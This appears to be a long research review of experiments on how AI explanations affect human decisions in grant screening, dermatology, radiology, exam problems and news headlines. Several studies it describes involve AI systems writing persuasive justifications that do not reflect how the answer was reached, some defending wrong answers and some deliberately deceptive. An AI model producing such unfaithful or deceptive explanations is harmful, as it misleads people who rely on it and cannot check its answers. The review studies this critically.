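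Suppose a bank's marketing manager receives the age chart with a note that income peaks at 38. That is a plausible age for good pay, so she aims a campaign for an expensive account at 38-year-olds, and few of them sign up. She would probably blame the offer or the economy. An outsider would find it hard to trace the failure to the chart, because they would have to discover the filled-in ages and show that she would have chosen differently without them. Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers plant the faults themselves and can compare people who saw different charts.

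In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 34% reported a complete understanding of the AI they use and 46% only a partial one. The main reason was that firms used models from other companies, which they understood less well than models they had built themselves. A firm that buys a model may have no analyst who can examine its training data or retrain it, which rules out several of the tests described earlier.

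These figures are self-ratings, so they are probably too optimistic, as the ratings of Kaur and colleagues' participants were. Naqvi and colleagues tried a self-rating questionnaire in an early round of recruitment and dropped it because almost everyone rated themselves highly. Some firms that reported a partial understanding may understand their models better than some that reported a complete one, because it takes knowledge to notice gaps in one's understanding.

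Some employees have to pass on explanations of decisions they cannot change. Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI Generated Decisions* describes a large German bank that researchers followed from 2019 to 2025. An AI system decided on loan applications by itself, and loan officers could not override it. They still had to justify its decisions to customers, typically using a few bullet points that listed the rules behind a rejection. Such an officer needs the explanation to sound convincing even if she privately disagrees with the decision.

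Managers may also prefer not to know how a model makes its predictions. In a study of loan decisions reported by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, Alex Chan found that people were happy to use an AI system's predictions but avoided explanations of them when financial incentives conflicted with fairness. A manager whose bonus depends on a profitable model has a reason not to ask whether it relies on something unfair, and even a faithful explanation won't help if she never looks at it.

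### A recommendation with reasons attached

A language model can give a manager a recommendation and the reasons for it without an analyst in between. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested the effect of such reasons in a real competition. MIT Solve, which runs funding challenges for projects with a social purpose, had to screen entries for its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Between them, 228 reviewers made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each, on whether 48 proposals were good enough for the next round.

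Lane and colleagues randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions:

- no AI assistance
- a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal
- the same recommendation with written reasons

The researchers describe the reasons as plausible narratives, not as accounts of how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. Not all the screeners were managers, but their task resembled that of many managers, who have to sift through more proposals than anyone has time to study.

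The researchers have revised the paper several times. According to its newest abstract, on TECHNIS's *Current Seminar* page for a talk in November 2026, the recommendation improved screeners' decisions when it came alone but not when it came with reasons, although they followed it more often with reasons. They became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more proposals that should have gone through.

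*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology firm Okoone, gives figures from the 2026 version. Screeners who worked without AI made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time. Those who saw its recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, whether or not it came with reasons. Since the reasons can have done little to raise overall agreement, their main effect must have been on which recommendations screeners followed.

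As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose GPT-4 recommends rejecting 60 of 100 proposals and passing 40. When it gives no reasons, a screener follows 45 of the rejections and 30 of the passes. When it gives reasons, the screener follows 51 of the rejections and 24 of the passes. The screener agrees with GPT-4 on 75 proposals in both cases, but rejects 55 in the first (45 that GPT-4 would reject and 10 that it would pass) and 67 in the second (51 and 16). A company that monitored only how often its staff agreed with the AI would see no change.

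Lane and colleagues call it a "productive override" when a person correctly rejects the model's recommendation. The narrative reasons made such overrides rarer. Lane and colleagues write that the narratives did this by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification" (quoted in Wright 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). They also link the effect to the illusion of explanatory depth.

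Rejections may be a special case because people often give negative information more weight than positive information. Rejecting a proposal also does not commit the organisation to anything, and the screener can use the written reasons to defend the decision. A loan officer who has to justify a refusal might welcome written reasons too.

### What counted as a correct decision

No one can yet know which of the 48 proposals deserved to succeed. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched the judgement of a panel of four human experts. A "false negative" was a proposal that a screener rejected but the panel would have advanced. Lane and colleagues observe that the quality of a creative idea is often hard to measure even after someone has put it into practice.

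The panel's judgments are more reliable for comparing the conditions than for measuring the true quality of the proposals. Screeners were randomly assigned to the three conditions and judged against the same benchmark, so random mistakes by the panel would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. A consistent bias is more of a problem, because if the four experts were unusually generous, anything that made screeners stricter would seem to produce more false negatives. The experiment gives good evidence that written reasons led people to reject proposals that four experts liked, but weaker evidence that they led people to reject good health projects.

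The conclusions about quality also changed between versions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues reported that both kinds of AI assistance beat unaided screening, but the 2026 abstract reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. So it is uncertain whether a recommendation with reasons is better than no AI. In both versions, adding reasons to a recommendation brought no improvement.

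### When the reader has something to check

The earliest version of the paper separates objective criteria, which a screener could settle from facts in the application, from subjective ones. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, adding reasons made no significant difference to whether screeners followed the recommendation. When the grounds were subjective, and screeners had less to check the reasons against, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons.

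The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on its advice were more likely to overrule it, particularly when the advice came with reasons. Reasons may help people who examine them, or people who already doubted the recommendation may have gone looking for grounds to reject it. The click data are consistent with both.

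Experts and other screeners responded in much the same way. But the 72 "experts" were people with ties to MIT Solve, including employees and financial sponsors, and a sponsor may know little about health projects. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how a specialist in the subject would respond.

GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026. A newer model would probably give better recommendations and more persuasive reasons for them. Better recommendations would leave fewer errors for people to catch, but more persuasive reasons could make people less likely to catch them.

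Pushing reviewers towards rejection does less harm in some kinds of work. Okoone reports that the researchers name fraud detection and compliance as areas where a company may want a more cautious reviewer. A fraud team might accept some needless investigations to miss fewer thefts, while a fund looking for unusual ideas loses most by turning down the best one.

In 2021, Sérgio Jesus and colleagues published an experiment in which fraud analysts reviewed real transactions using the data alone, the data and a model's risk score, or the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a similar method. The analysts were slowest but most accurate with the data alone. Adding the score made them less accurate, and adding an explanation to the score restored only part of the lost accuracy. In the MIT Solve competition, by contrast, the recommendation worked better without explanations, but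 in both experiments people made their best decisions without an explanation.

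## Medical diagnosis: lay people, students and physicians compared

Medical images, unlike the proposals in the MIT Solve competition, often have a correct diagnosis already established by a biopsy or a specialist. Researchers can therefore count how often people make a mistake when the AI does. They can also give AI advice with explanations to people with very different amounts of medical knowledge.

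*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three groups on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

| | Lay people | Primary care physicians | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 623 | 153 | 320 |
| Task | Decide whether a mole is harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer | Name the skin disease, with up to three guesses | Same as the physicians |
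| Images per person | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Images on which the AI was right | 10 | 9.5 on average | 9.5 on average |

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of advice. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence level. One group saw nothing else, and the other three each saw one addition: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few written reasons. Some participants judged each image alone and then again with the AI's advice. The rest saw the advice first and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

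### Reasons for another model's diagnosis

An image classifier made the diagnoses, and a separate model, GPT-4V (a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images), wrote the reasons for them. The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, whether or not it was correct, and asked it to explain the diagnosis in short bullet points, using only criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its diagnosis, so its reasons could be faithful to that process only by coincidence.

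In one case, the classifier misclassified a harmless but unusual-looking mole as a melanoma. GPT-4V's reasons included "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but irregular, harmless moles can also be asymmetric. A reader who checked the photograph might well have found the statement accurate and become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

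Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. They add that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone, so a more hesitant explanation might have had a smaller effect.

### What the reasons did to lay people's accuracy

Lay people judged 69.7% of the images correctly on their own and 75.8% with the AI's advice. The table shows the change in their accuracy from their own first judgement, in percentage points.

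| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of advice that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when to follow it.

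When people saw written reasons with the AI's diagnosis, the change in their accuracy was 34.5 points higher on images the AI got right than on images it got wrong. When they saw the diagnosis alone, this gap was 23.2 points. The 11.3-point difference between the two gaps was statistically significant. However, the effect of written reasons on accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the diagnosis alone on the images the AI got right, on those it got wrong, or on all images together.

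Even poor explanations could persuade lay people. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness in diagnosis. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written reasons raised accuracy by roughly 10 points more than heat maps or similar images did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. When the AI was wrong, written reasons weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

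### When an explanation is worth having

In the loan officer example at the start, a persuasive explanation raised agreement with the model but lowered the number of correct decisions. The lay people in this experiment also agreed with the AI more, but they made more correct decisions because the AI was right often enough for the extra agreement to help.

Let *p* be the share of images on which the AI is right. The average change in accuracy is then

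with written reasons: 13.4*p* − 21.1(1 − *p*)

with the diagnosis only: 8.6*p* − 14.6(1 − *p*)

In the experiment *p* was 10/12, or 83.3%, which gives gains of about 7.7 and 4.7 points, close to the measured averages. Written reasons beat the bare diagnosis when what they add on the AI's right answers outweighs what they cost on its wrong ones:

4.8*p* > 6.5(1 − *p*), so *p* > 6.5 / 11.3 ≈ 58%

| AI right on | With written reasons | Diagnosis only |
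|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 58% | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 75% | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| 83.3% | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |

At the break-even point of 58%, both kinds of advice leave people worse off than no AI. The diagnosis with reasons starts to help when the AI is right on about 61% of images, and the bare diagnosis at about 63%. On these figures, any AI accurate enough to help would be slightly more useful with reasons than without.

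The calculation assumes that the four effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, and they may not. People who used an AI that was wrong on a third of the images might notice and follow it less. A weaker AI would also make mistakes on easier images, where people are more likely to know the right answer. The 58% break-even point rests on imprecise estimates, so the true figure could be well above or below it.

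The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. Mistaking a harmless mole for a melanoma may lead to an unnecessary appointment, while missing a melanoma can delay treatment for cancer. With the AI's advice, lay people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by an insignificant 0.5 points on melanomas, so nearly all the improvement was in avoiding the less serious mistake. Half the moles in the experiment were melanomas, a far higher share than among the moles people photograph at home, so the average would also differ in ordinary use.

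### Did the physicians catch the errors?

The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever kind of advice they saw. Zewe's article for MIT News says they "caught AI errors", and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls their expertise a firewall. The data support these claims less than they seem to.

Naming a disease from a photograph is much harder than choosing between two options, and without AI the physicians' first choice was correct on only 11.5% of images. Bad advice could therefore have lowered their accuracy by at most about 11.5 points, compared with about 70 points for the lay people. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong answer to another, such as from "psoriasis" to the AI's equally wrong "Lyme disease". Counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis would be a better test of whether it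 misled them.

The sample was also small for this purpose. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of advice and order, an average of 19 in each, and each physician saw only two or three wrong diagnoses from the AI. The researchers recruited the physicians through clinical networks and online platforms. Their tables for the physicians include an "under 18" age group, so at least one participant probably gave a false age or was not a physician.

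The physicians' accuracy is better evidence that they did not simply copy the AI. With its advice, their first choice was correct on about 33% of images and one of their three guesses was correct on about 60%, while the AI was right on about 79%. Many physicians apparently kept their own diagnosis in first place and listed the AI's below it. This protects against the AI's mistakes but wastes many of its correct answers. To catch the AI's errors, physicians would have to reject wrong advice more readily than correct advice.

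Their caution would have been more useful outside the experiment. The researchers chose images so that the AI would be right on 79% of them, but in their own tests on the four diseases they studied most closely, its accuracy averaged 48%.

Written reasons improved the physicians' accuracy least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone, although the difference was not statistically significant, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). But with written reasons, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Among lay people, written reasons had the opposite effect when the AI was wrong. A physician who can compare the reasons with the photograph may be better able to judge how far to trust a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis gets no better.

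An older experiment, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, had more room to detect harm. In it, 457 hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

An ordinary AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps accompanied its predictions. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Predictions from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With heat maps, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The heat maps could highlight parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, which should have warned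 clinicians about the model, but they evidently made little use of this information.

These clinicians knew enough to do well on their own, but bad advice still misled them. The cases, the AI and the kind of bias all differed from those in the skin experiment, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is a better guide to how bad advice affects clinicians who would have been right without it.

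### Students on the physicians' task

Xu and colleagues recruited the medical students because the lay people's task and the physicians' task were not comparable. The students had to name the same diseases from the same images as the physicians, so comparing these two groups is a better way to judge the effect of training.

The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got wrong every image that the AI got wrong. After adjusting for age, experience and other characteristics, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential (margin of error 0.4 to 13 points). In both groups, people who rated their knowledge of skin disease higher were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential, as were people who did better on three short reasoning puzzles.

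This supports the view that expertise protects people, but the definition of deference does not separate following the AI from lacking knowledge. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and is right on 11.5% of images. The chance of getting two particular images wrong is 0.885 × 0.885, or 78%. Most such physicians would therefore count as deferential to the AI. If students knew less than physicians, more of them would count as deferential even if both groups followed the AI equally often. The analysis adjusted for self-rated knowledge but not for how well each person did without AI, so it only partly deals with this problem.

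The same problem affects another widely reported result. Deferential lay people were right on 65.8% of images before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but people who are worse at judging moles are bound to get more of the AI's difficult images wrong, so the definition of "deferential" guarantees some difference between the groups.

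Columbia DBMI's article also states that physicians' resilience increased directly with clinical experience, but the estimates were less regular. Compared with participants who had one to three years of experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16 points less likely to be deferential, but those with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

People who see the AI's answer before forming their own may anchor on it, meaning they adjust too little from it. Xu and colleagues report that showing the AI's answer first made people more deferential, and Xu told Columbia DBMI that written reasons shown first had a particularly strong effect on physicians.

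Their results point weakly in that direction. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 7 to 10 percentage points higher when the AI came first, depending on the kind of advice. Among physicians with written reasons, it was 19 points higher, or 12 after adjustment. None of these differences was statistically significant. With an average of 19 physicians in each condition, a 19-point gap is about four people.

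Final accuracy was almost the same in either order. The differences, half a point among lay people and 2 points among physicians, could easily be due to chance. Accuracy barely changed when people who had seen the AI first reconsidered without it, perhaps because they still remembered its answer. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the common advice to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer.

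### Misleading explanations in an exam

In the skin experiment, explanations were wrong when the classifier happened to be wrong. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) controlled whether the explanations were correct. They gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had completed their foundational courses but had not started their main clinical training. A third of them got no explanation, a third got correct AI explanations, and a third got misleading ones of similar length and format. The misleading explanations often started from accurate statements and drew a wrong conclusion, as the one about the asymmetrical mole did.

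Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the main figures.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Wrong answers that fell on the option the misleading explanation promoted | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount. With correct explanations, students were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. With misleading explanations, they were about equally confident in both, so they could no longer use their confidence to judge which answers might be wrong.

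Some explanations were much more persuasive than others. On questions with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students who saw the explanation chose the wrong answer it promoted, compared with 18% of students who saw no explanation. On questions with less persuasive explanations, the figures were 42% and 23%.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is clear, but it is puzzling that correct explanations didn't help. Students who saw misleading explanations chose the wrong answer the explanation supported on about 64% of all questions (70% of the 91% they got wrong). If students had followed correct explanations as often, their score with those explanations would have been far above 23%. The correct explanations may have pointed less directly to an answer, or something about these questions may have made the false conclusions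 more appealing.

Without explanations, the students were also close to guessing. If each question had five options, guessing would give 20% correct answers and put a quarter of the wrong answers on any particular wrong option, which almost exactly matches the results. The trial therefore shows how an explanation affects people who have little idea of the answer, but it is weaker evidence about students who already have a diagnosis in mind. Each student also saw either only correct or only misleading explanations, whereas real AI systems give a mix of both.

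Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, also studied students who had not yet started clinical training. AI helped most when a student's own diagnosis was weakest, but the students did not seem able to tell whether it had improved their answers or made them worse.

More experienced students may do better with supervision. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, compare Teng and colleagues' trial with a survey of 372 senior students who used AI for a year alongside experienced clinicians. Students who used AI more actively later reported knowing more about it, and those who reported knowing more tended to have higher scores for critical thinking. But the students rated themselves, and the experiments with SHAP charts showed that self-ratings are a poor measure of understanding.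 The survey also did not test whether students could spot a wrong explanation.

### Explanations in a specialist's own terms

The most favourable evidence comes from specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains its diagnoses with the criteria dermatologists use and marks the relevant regions of the image. It made dermatologists more confident in their own diagnoses and more trusting of the system than an AI without explanations did. More confidence is not necessarily an improvement, since Teng and colleagues' students also became more confident when the explanations were false. Xu and colleagues cite the study as one in which explanations did not significantly change final accuracy.

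A second experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists judged 16 images of moles and melanomas, with the AI's diagnosis alone and with explanations added. Their average accuracy, counting melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 79.9% without the explanations and 82.7% with them. The 2.8-point difference amounts to less than half an image per person. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

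Eye tracking also showed that the dermatologists looked at more points in the image when they disagreed with the AI or when the mole was complex, which suggests that disagreement made them examine the image more closely. When an explanation names a feature and marks its location, a dermatologist can check it, but a lay person looking at the same place may not know what an irregular border looks like.

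Written explanations from a language model can help specialists too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases with scans. Some worked alone, and others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who got the step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

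Part of the second advantage may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its steps and on 15 when it did not. That one extra correct case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. In a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness across all the cases, they still had an advantage.

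GPT-4's explanations also did not seem to make radiologists more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, although they did with lay people. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases, whether they had seen the step-by-step explanation or little more than the answer. Some of them would probably have made the same mistake without AI.

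The results were very different when GPT-4 listed five diagnoses. When the first one was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80% if it was not. The list should have encouraged them to think more widely, since physicians often list alternatives to avoid settling on one too early. Some of the difference between formats may be because GPT-4 made its mistakes on somewhat different cases in each.

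## Readers who cannot verify the answer

People who ask a language model about a tax rule or a physics problem usually do so because they don't know the answer, and they often have nothing to check the explanation against. The explanation is then their main evidence about whether the answer is right, even though it comes from the same model. A radiologist, by contrast, can compare an AI system's explanation with the scan.

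### Exam problems that readers could not solve

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment on readers in this situation. It used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an argument about such a problem but rarely enough to solve it. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

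The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation:

- the model's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, similar to what many commercial reasoning models show their users
- a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct
- arguments for and against the answer

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the last two kinds after R1 had answered. For the one-sided explanation, V3 had to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when it was wrong, much as GPT-4V had to justify the skin classifier's diagnoses.

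| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The figures for wrong answers accepted follow from two of the other columns. Because half the answers were right, the share of correct judgements *A* is the average of the share of right answers accepted, *R*, and the share of wrong answers rejected, 1 − *W*:

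*A* = (*R* + 1 − *W*) / 2, so *W* = 1 + *R* − 2*A*

For people who saw only the answer, *W* = 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533. The paper also reports this rate directly, and its figures differ from these by little more than a percentage point.

With one-sided explanations, people accepted 14 points more of the right answers and 5 points more of the wrong ones. With arguments for and against, they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues write that no other kind of explanation had both effects, but in their figures the summary also had both, to a smaller degree.

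### A headline stronger than its data

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In their table, this share was highest among people who saw no explanation. This contradicts their claim in the introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations, which they call "persuasive but not informative" in the abstract, significantly increased false trust. They acknowledge the result in a footnote and suggest that people with little knowledge of the subject could not judge an answer without an explanation.

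The acceptance rate for wrong answers is better evidence for the paper's argument, but it is still weak. Each group judged only 100 wrong answers, so the increase with one-sided explanations is about five answers. The standard error of the difference between two groups of this size is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily have produced that increase, or the 6-point decrease with arguments for and against. The paper reports no significance tests for these results.

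The explanations also seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw only the answer accepted right answers 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 17 points with one-sided explanations and 21 with either the trace or the arguments for and against. If the explanations had only persuaded people, they would have raised both acceptance rates equally and left the gap at 8. Perhaps DeepSeek V3 was worse at writing a convincing case for a wrong answer.

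Participants also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, and 58.9% with the trace. Arguments for and against did best on problems that people thought they might solve given time (64.0%). Among people who said they already knew the answer, those who saw only the model's answer did best (80.0%) and those who saw arguments for and against did worst (61.5%), possibly because the arguments against a right answer made them doubt it. Some of these groups contain few judgements, so the differences are only suggestive.

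### What an argument against can offer

One of the problems was to evaluate an integral, and the model's answer was right. The arguments against it said the model might have misused a symmetry, dropped a factor of one half or made a sign error, but didn't show that it had. Readers who can do the integral could check for each mistake, but others learn only that such mistakes are possible, which is true of any answer.

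Even so, the arguments helped people choose which answers to accept, rather than just making them more suspicious. People accepted 57.3% of answers whether they saw arguments for and against or no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right when they saw the arguments. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that explanations of this kind have also shown promise when people check factual claims, and that they may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it.

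How often the model is right determines whether people judge its answers better with arguments for and against them or with a reasoning trace. In this experiment, people judged equally many answers correctly with either, because those with the trace accepted about 8 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers. If acceptance rates stayed the same with a model that was right 80% of the time, people would judge about 70% of answers correctly with the trace and 65% with arguments for and against. They would be correct 80% of the time if they accepted every answer. For readers like these, arguments against a fairly reliable model's answers are worth having mainly when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

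Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written without seeing how R1 worked, but for only 56.5% of R1's own traces.

People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. They judged correctly more often when they didn't find it helpful (67% versus 56%), because they rejected most of those answers and most were wrong. One possible reason unhelpful traces went with wrong answers is that R1's traces were more muddled when it was struggling, a clue that readers can notice without knowing any physics but that a polished explanation removes.

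### Fluent reasons or the model's probabilities

A model can also show the probability it assigns to each possible answer. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared showing these probabilities with giving written reasons, using visual puzzles in which one panel of a three-by-three grid is missing. A hundred students of scientific and technical subjects, in five groups of 20, each attempted ten hard puzzles. The AI got six of the ten right, while students without AI got 24.6% right.

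Cohen and colleagues counted a "recovery" when a student rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one. Students who saw a language model's explanation recovered in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), and students who saw the model's probability for every option recovered in 30 of 80 (37.5%). When the AI was right, students agreed with it 84.2% of the time with explanations and 75.8% with probabilities. Overall, they were right on 57.0% of puzzles with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

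The first version of the paper concluded that fluent explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from errors. It reported a significant difference in recovery rates (p < .001), but gave the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one may have been copied over the other. In the revised version, now titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the differences in recovery are not significant (p = .055). Because that result is so close to the usual threshold and each group had 20 people, it is still unclear whether explanations make recovery harder on these puzzles.

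The list of probabilities also included the model's second choice, which gave students who doubted the first answer a hint about what to choose instead, while the explanation supported only one answer. Some of the extra recoveries may therefore have come from the second choice being right, and not from a better sense of when to doubt the model.

In a smaller experiment with 27 students, explanations raised confidence without raising accuracy. The students answered 37.0% of puzzles correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either written or a heat map. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

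Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was again right on six out of ten questions, but the result was very different.

| | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
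| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students given the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. They followed the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, so the explanations helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

An LSAT question contains the whole argument in words, so a reader can check a written explanation against it line by line, whereas checking a written explanation of a visual puzzle requires turning the words back into shapes. The model used for the puzzles also often spread its probabilities over several options, while the one used for the LSAT questions frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues caution that the two experiments also used different models and explanations, so the results cannot show which difference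 mattered.

Other research on confidence figures is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that written explanations did not significantly affect how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness, but that showing the AI's confidence improved it. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability without making their decisions more accurate. If a model is 80% confident in each of ten answers, the figure does not help a reader find the two that are probably wrong.

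### Reasons for false conclusions

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that they had generated and selected to support false conclusions. The wrong explanations discussed so far came from a model's own mistakes or from a general instruction to defend its answers. In this study, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their rating. Some people saw only the label, while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3.

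An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 23,840 observations from 1,192 people, apparently because it also includes people who judged trivia statements.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive reasons increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the label caused most of the harm and the reasons made it a little over 40% worse.

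Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is less alarming than it sounds, because deceptive explanations have more room to change ratings. They contradict what people are likely to believe already, while an honest explanation supporting a true headline cannot raise the rating much if the reader already believes it.

Readers who can't check an AI system's facts may still be able to check its logic. Suppose a headline reads "Mayor opens new bridge in May", and the system labels it false "because the bridge did not open until June". If the reason is true, the headline must be false. If the system instead writes "because the bridge cost too much", the reason doesn't support the label, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about the bridge. Danry and colleagues call the second kind of reason logically invalid.

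People believed false headlines less when the deceptive reasons were invalid than when they were valid. This suggests that some readers noticed the gap in the logic, and Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to look for such gaps. But invalid reasons did not significantly protect belief in true headlines, and the estimate pointed slightly towards more harm. The comparison also used 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, so a few unusually weak explanations could have produced the result. Learning to spot invalid reasons would not help against a valid argument from a false premise.

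Among people who saw deceptive explanations, those who rated their knowledge of a topic higher believed false headlines more. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason. But participants rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so a persuasive explanation may also have made them feel better informed. Deceptive explanations had no significantly different effect on the beliefs of people who scored higher on a test of whether they stop to question their first answer.

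### Right answers with wrong reasons

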